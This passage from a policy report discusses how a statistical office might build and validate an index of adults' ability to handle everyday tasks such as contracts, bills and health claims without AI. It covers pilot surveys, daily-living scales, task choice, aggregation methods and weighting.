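A country should pilot the survey with about 800 people before it pays for 5,000. If researchers chose them independently, 800 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop in scores among those who had just used AI. Paying a randomly chosen half of the participants for correct answers would show whether effort changes scores by a similar amount. If the paid participants scored 10 points higher, the full survey would have to pay everyone in every round, or it might record changes in motivation as changes in skill.

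The pilot would also have to show that enough people agree to take part. PIAAC interviewers already have a short doorstep questionnaire for people who don't speak the language of the test. A similar one could ask those who refuse how often they use AI. If heavy users refused twice as often as others and no reasonable weighting could correct for it, the survey should not go ahead in that form. Interviewers would need to confirm that phones, smart glasses and earpieces were out of reach during the unaided half. Some people would have to take both sets of tasks without AI, to check that the sets are about equally hard.

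Finally, the scores have to predict how people manage when they lose AI in their own lives. Researchers could pay 200 of the participants to give up AI for two weeks and have judges who did not know the scores rate their work. That sample would be large enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between unaided scores and the quality of the work. If the scores predicted quality no better than people's own guesses did, a government could save money by going back to asking people how well they would manage.

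## Which tasks should count, and how much?

Before the interviews begin, someone has to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the scores. Depending on these choices, the same people could seem to be losing their unaided ability or keeping it. An index of unaided ability therefore partly reflects a judgement about which abilities people ought to have.

### Scales of daily living

Doctors and nurses who care for older people have used such indexes since the 1960s to judge how much help a patient needs. The best known, published by Sidney Katz and colleagues in 1963, covers six basic functions: bathing, dressing, using the toilet, getting in and out of bed or a chair, continence and eating. In a common version, the *Katz Index of Independence in Activities of Daily Living (Katz ADL)*, patients get one point for each function they manage without supervision, direction or personal help. M.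 Powell Lawton and Elaine Brody's 1969 scale covers eight tasks that are more complex: using the telephone, shopping, preparing food, housekeeping, laundry, travelling, taking medicine and handling money.

The scales often record what people do instead of what they can do. MDCalc's *Katz Index of Independence in Activities of Daily Living (ADL)* tells clinicians to count patients who refuse to perform a function as dependent, even if they are physically able. That makes sense for planning care, because somebody still has to wash a patient who refuses to wash themselves. But under the same rule Ruth, who gives every contract to AI, would count as unable to summarise one. *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms*, a 2026 study of care homes in Poland and Slovakia, had this problem with the Lawton scale, since residents may not cook or shop simply because the home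 does it for them.

Household tasks have caused the most trouble. Clinicians traditionally scored women on all eight of Lawton and Brody's tasks but left out food preparation, housekeeping and laundry for men, according to the Hartford Institute for Geriatric Nursing's *The Lawton Instrumental Activities of Daily Living (IADL) Scale*. This kept men who had never cooked from looking disabled, but it also meant that a widower who could not prepare his own meals might score 5 out of 5. The current advice is to assess everyone on all eight tasks, though some researchers still use the old method. *Socioeconomic Factors and Prevalence of Functional Dependence*, a 2026 study in the Indian city of Srinagar, asked men about all eight tasks but scored them on five, because most Indian households follow traditional gender roles.

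Scoring men on all eight tasks of the Lawton scale can make them look less able than they are. In *Proposition of a corrected measure of the Lawton instrumental activities*, a study of 2,391 older patients, women averaged 4.72 points and men 3.49. With a corrected score, the averages were 4.82 and 4.26, which removed more than half of the difference. A Swedish study, *Relationships and gender differences within and between assessments*, found women more independent in cooking and housework overall, but found no such difference among people who lived alone. Its test also left out car care and small repairs, tasks that might have favoured men. An index of unaided ability could be misleading in the same way for couples in which one partner has always done the paperwork, because the other would score badly on contracts for reasons unrelated to AI.

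The tasks also differ in how much ability earns a point. The Merck Manuals' *Lawton Instrumental Activities of Daily Living Scale* gives a point to someone who answers the telephone but never dials, and none to someone who can shop alone only for small items. The total score counts every point equally despite these different standards.

### Choosing the tasks

A task has a better claim to a place on the list if it comes up often, if failing at it does serious harm, if people now give much of it to AI, and if they could not easily get other help. For someone who cannot do the task alone, a rough formula combines all four:

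yearly loss without AI = times a year × share done with AI × chance of no other help × cost of a failure

The figures below are invented, and for finding a route the tool is satellite navigation.

| Task | Times a year | Done with the tool | No other help | Cost of a failure | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a health claim | 12 | 40% | 25% | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Reading a contract | 2 | 50% | 60% | $1,000 | $600 |
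| Writing a complaint | 4 | 70% | 50% | $100 | $140 |
| Checking a bill | 24 | 10% | 50% | $40 | $48 |
| Finding a route | 50 | 90% | 10% | $10 | $45 |

Finding a route is the most frequent and most delegated task, but it comes last because a lost driver can usually ask someone. Judging a health claim comes first only because a mistake is assumed to cost 2,000 dollars on average, with many mistakes harmless and a few terrible. If the average were 100 dollars, the task would drop to third. Nobody has good figures for these costs, so the order depends largely on whose guesses are used.

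The formula also leaves out reasons for counting a task that have nothing to do with cost. For example, people may want to write to a grieving friend themselves, or need to weigh advice about their own treatment. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities could help check that the tasks don't leave out a whole area of life, though it is too general to help choose between a task involving a contract and one involving a bill.

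AI companies' usage figures help with only one of the four criteria. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the leading uses. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises an earlier study in which practical guidance made up about 29% of messages. Information-seeking, which included a question about what to look for in a health plan, had grown from 14% to 24%. These figures support putting complaints and health claims on the list. They are less informative about tasks at work, because OpenAI's September 2026 data on individual messages excludes company accounts and its coding tool, Codex.

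The share of messages about a task also differs from the share of that task that people hand over to AI. Suppose a woman sends 1,000 messages a year, 100 of them about cooking and 4 about contracts. If she cooks 300 meals and signs two contracts, AI may have helped with both contracts but with at most about a third of the meals. Usage shares can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. An index weighted by such figures would have changed with the school calendar. A survey that asked people who or what helped them with the last contract they read would be a better guide.

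Whoever writes the index must then define each task precisely. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) recommends stating the task, the criteria for success, the permitted help and the timing. For example, "reading a contract" could mean finding the notice period and the clause that lets the landlord raise the rent in a three-page tenancy agreement, within 30 minutes. People could use a dictionary, and a screen reader if they normally use one, but not AI. If the task were instead to spot a missing clause in a 40-page supply contract, most people would fail.

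### Two people with the same average

Suppose the index has four tasks, each marked out of 100. Asha scores 90 on contracts, 90 on complaints, 10 on bills and 10 on health claims. Ben scores 50 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50, which overstates Asha's ability to deal with an incorrect hospital bill.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, puts more emphasis on low scores:

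Asha: (90 × 90 × 10 × 10)^(1/4) = 30

Ben: (50 × 50 × 50 × 50)^(1/4) = 50

With an arithmetic mean, gaining 10 points on any task raises Asha's result by 2.5. With a geometric mean, improving on bills from 10 to 20 raises it by 5.7, while improving on contracts from 90 to 100 raises it by only 0.8. This seems right if she needs to be able to do every task, since being excellent at contracts won't help her with a bill. But a geometric mean also gives zero overall to anyone who scores zero on one task, however well they do on the others.

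Neither average shows how many people can't reach an acceptable standard. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, developed a method for measuring poverty that would. It uses two cutoffs. The first is a pass mark for each task. The second is the number of tasks a person must fail before they count as poor or, in this case, as lacking fallback capability overall. The choice of cutoffs decides whether Asha or Ben has a problem:

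| Pass mark | Fails at least 1 | Fails at least 2 | Fails at least 3 | Fails all 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Asha | Asha | Nobody | Nobody |
| 60 | Both | Both | Ben | Ben |

The union approach counts everyone who fails at least one task, and the intersection approach counts only those who fail every task. Both work badly with a long list. If people had a 90% chance of passing each of 12 tasks, independently of the others, 72% would fail at least one and practically nobody would fail all 12. About 11% would fail three or more, which is a more useful group to look for. The Srinagar study used the union approach, classing people as independent only if they had a perfect score.

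The percentage of people who cross the second cutoff is easy to understand, but it doesn't change when someone who already fails two tasks starts to fail a third. Alkire and Foster's main measure, the adjusted headcount, corrects this:

adjusted headcount = share of people who cross the second cutoff × average share of tasks they fail

If 200 of 1,000 adults fail at least two of the four tasks, and those 200 fail 2.5 tasks on average, the adjusted headcount is 0.2 × (2.5/4) = 0.125. If 40 of them then fail one more task each, the share of adults who fail at least two tasks is still 20%, but the adjusted headcount rises to 0.135.

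The measure can also be broken down by task and by group. Alkire and Foster tried it on 45,884 American adults, using income, health, health insurance and schooling, and counted people as poor if they fell short on at least two. Hispanic people made up 37.5% of those below the income line but 46.6% of the poor by this count, mainly because so many lacked insurance or a high school diploma. African Americans' share fell from 20% to 16%. Both calculations used the same people, so the choice of dimensions changed which groups appeared to need help most. The choice of unaided tasks could do the same.

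Counting failures ignores how badly people fail. With a pass mark of 60, Ben fails twice as many tasks as Asha, but he misses by only 10 points each time and she misses by 50. Alkire and Foster have a second measure that averages the shortfalls as a fraction of the pass mark, counting a pass as zero. It gives Asha 0.42 and Ben 0.17. This comparison is fair only if 10 points mean about the same on a bill as on a health claim, which is hard to arrange. The adjusted headcount doesn't require this because it uses only whether a person passed or failed each task.

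Alkire and Foster suggest that their adjusted headcount can measure "unfreedom", because it counts things people lack the capability to do. They build on work by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, who measured freedom by counting the options a person has. An index built this way would closely reflect effective choice only if people valued the tasks about equally and examiners allowed all the help that people would still have without AI.

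### Whose weights?

So far each task has counted equally. If contracts and complaints each got 40% of the weight and the other two tasks 10% each, Asha's arithmetic mean would be 74. With the weights reversed, it would be 26. Ben would average 50 in either case. Weights can change real rankings just as much. *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) cites a study of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. Depending on the weights, any of 134 areas could rank first, and 59 of those could also rank last.

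Equal weights, the most common choice, let whoever writes the task list decide how much each subject counts, even though they look neutral. If three of five tasks involve money, money gets 60% of the weight.

Statistical methods take the weights from the scores themselves. Principal component analysis gives more weight to tasks whose scores rise and fall together, and less to those that go their own way. Route-finding might well get a low weight because it has little to do with reading, which is no reason to think it matters less. Another method gives each task a weight equal to the share of people who can do it, on the theory that people feel a lack more keenly when few others share it. This would be a disaster for tracking the effects of AI. Before any rescaling, each task would add this much to the measured loss:

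share who can do the task × share who cannot

When half the population can do the task, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the share then falls to 30%, the result falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This drop would count as an improvement on the index, even though it happened because fewer people could do the task.

Experts can set the weights by dividing 100 points among the tasks. Decancq and Lugo describe a German exercise in which 400 experts from very different backgrounds did this for indicators of air pollution and largely agreed. They would probably agree less about unaided ability, because lawyers see people who signed bad contracts and doctors see people who believed bad health advice. Experts would be more useful for estimating how much harm each failure does than for deciding how much each task should count.

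The public has a better claim to decide which tasks should count, and how much. Poverty researchers have asked people which possessions everyone should be able to afford, and Björn Halleröd weighted each item by the share of people who called it a necessity. A survey could similarly ask which tasks every adult should be able to do without AI. But the majority might undervalue tasks that only a minority needs, such as appealing against a refused benefit.

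Using each person's own weights would avoid that problem. A tenant could put more weight on leases and a homeowner more on insurance. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that such measures can use the trade-offs people actually make but need a lot of data. Relying on people's own weights is also risky here, because someone who has lost a skill may conclude that it never mattered, as Pettit's prisoner comes to like prison. In a related method, each person gets whichever weights give them the highest score. Asha would get 90, which would hide the fact that she can't check a bill.

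Public preferences seem the best starting point for the weights, with a survey that oversamples people who depend on the less common tasks. But no survey can prove that the weights are right, since what people can do, or say they value, doesn't establish what they ought to be able to do. Decancq and Lugo recommend checking whether the results hold under other reasonable weights. The choice of weights would hardly matter if unaided ability fell under equal, expert and public weights alike, but a fall under only one of them should not be reported as a fall in the index.

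### One number or separate scores

The economist Martin Ravallion thought that many indexes should not exist in their current form. His paper *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011) criticised "mashup indices", composites whose producers can choose nearly everything because theory and established practice give them little guidance. An index of unaided ability would be a mashup index.

Ravallion's main complaint is that such indexes contain trade-offs that few readers notice and many would reject. By his calculation, the United Nations' 2010 Human Development Index valued an extra year of life expectancy at about 50 cents of yearly income per person in Zimbabwe and almost 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. This was an unintended result of multiplying scores for health, schooling and income, much as a geometric mean multiplies Asha's scores. Simple averages have hidden trade-offs too. In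 an equally weighted average of the five tasks above, a 10-point gain in finding routes would cancel out a 10-point loss in judging health claims.

He also doubts that one set of weights could suit everyone. Access to a school, for example, matters more to a household with children. Rankings can also look more certain than they are, even when a version with different weights correlates highly with the original, which producers often cite as reassurance. Ravallion compared two versions of a World Bank index with a correlation of 0.96, and found that switching between them would have changed aid by at least 20% for 31 of 77 countries. Trends may also depend on the weights. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* found that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold up under other weights.

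A single number attracts attention. Ravallion grants that the Human Development Index made many people more aware of aspects of welfare that income misses. But anyone who wants to act on an index soon has to break it into its components. Asha needs help with bills and health claims, while Ben needs a little practice at everything, and an adult education college can't tell from an average of 50 which course to offer either of them.

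Ravallion would rather see the components separately. That is nearly right for unaided ability, but separate averages leave out whether the same people fail at everything. Suppose that in two towns, 25% of adults fail each of the four tasks:

| | Fail each task | Fail at least one | Fail all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second town | 25% | 100% | 0% |

In the first town, a quarter of the adults can do none of the tasks, and losing AI would cause them the kind of accumulating trouble that Wolff and de-Shalit describe. In the second, everyone fails one task but could ask a neighbour who passed it. A statistics office should therefore publish the scores for each task and the number of people who fail one, two, three or four tasks. It need not publish a total, but readers who want one could choose their own weights on a website, as the OECD allows with its Better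 Life Index.

### Keeping the list honest

Some tasks will stop mattering. Few people now need to write a cheque, so a test of cheque-writing would count a harmless loss of ability. A task should come off the list when people no longer need its result, not just because they no longer do it themselves. For example, people will still need to complain about faulty goods even when AI writes every complaint.

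If the statistics office dropped tasks as soon as AI took them over, its index might never fall. Suppose people average 60 on each of ten tasks, and four years later their average scores on two of them have fallen to 30. The overall average is now 54, but it stays at 60 if the office removes those two tasks as outdated. To prevent this, the office should publish its reasons for each removal and report results for the old and new lists side by side for at least one round.

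The skills people need may also change. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), whose authors are developing a commercial test of this kind, advises examiners to find out first how well AI does each task alone. In the paper's simulations, a current model by itself could handle many familiar ways of making a task harder. The paper suggests testing what is left to the person, such as noticing information that arrives late and understanding what they have sent. For complaints, the index could add a second part in which people explain, without AI, what a letter in their name commits them to.

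Countries will also need different tasks. Doing a tax return unaided is a minor skill where the tax office fills in most returns. Where people settle disputes face to face, testing whether they can write a complaint may be a poor way to find out whether they can get their money back. An index could fix the purpose, such as getting a refund for faulty goods, and let each country choose the task. That would be fairer to the people tested but would weaken comparisons between countries. Countries shouldn't drop a task because local custom excuses some people from learning it, since they may suddenly need it, like the widower who couldn't cook. They also shouldn't leave out written complaints because everyone uses AI to write them, since the index is meant to measure that dependence.

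Publishing the list of tasks can also encourage institutions to raise their scores without improving the abilities the tasks are meant to measure. Ravallion recalls a cabinet minister whose president had told him to quickly improve the country's low position in the World Bank's ease of doing business ranking. The minister changed a few laws that counted towards the ranking, and the country's position improved markedly, but he admitted that its development was unlikely to benefit much. A school system judged on how well pupils write complaint letters could likewise drill them in one format.

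Some teaching to the test would be welcome, since adults who practise reading leases get better at reading leases. But they may not improve at related tasks they weren't told to practise. To check, the statistics office could keep a larger pool of tasks and include a few unannounced ones in every round, such as reading an insurance policy alongside the usual lease. If scores rose by 10 points on the announced tasks and by 1 point on the others, most of the gain would be due to coaching on the announced tasks.

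### Does it predict who copes?

The pilot survey's two-week trial without AI would be a reasonable first test of the index, but two weeks is short for observing the rare tasks where failure does the most damage. If people read two contracts a year, the trial's 200 participants would read only about 15 during it. Researchers would have to bring such tasks forward, for instance by paying for participants to complete overdue insurance renewals during the trial, or wait for a long AI outage or withdrawal and follow people who had already taken the test.

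Ravallion suggests letting results like these set the weights. Researchers would use a regression to estimate how much each task's score adds to a prediction of how well people cope, and could then discard the index. This would replace guesses with evidence, but a trial of 200 people is too small to estimate the weights well. If the five scores had correlations of 0.5 with one another and together explained a tenth of the differences in how people coped, each task's standardised weight would be about 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.09. The trial could show that the scores together predict coping, but not which tasks predict it best. With 5,000 people, the standard error would fall to about 0.02. Even then, the weights would reflect only how well each task predicts coping, and the public might still think some failures are worse than others.

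The index would also have to outperform predictors that are easier to collect. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with AI and then similar puzzles alone. Those who explained their thinking to the AI tended to do better afterwards (ρ = 0.36), and those who asked it for the solution tended to do worse (ρ = −0.22). Chat records might therefore give some indication of unaided ability without a test. But the researchers knew little about how well people played before they had help, so stronger players may have talked to the AI differently. Playing a board game on a single afternoon is also very different from tasks such as disputing a hospital bill.

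To compare the predictors fairly, researchers could use half the participants to develop predictions of coping from each separately: the index, a reading test, chat records, and education combined with people's own guesses. They could then check which predictions were most accurate for the other half. If the full set of tasks predicted coping no better than the reading score PIAAC already collects, a government would have little reason to pay for a new index.
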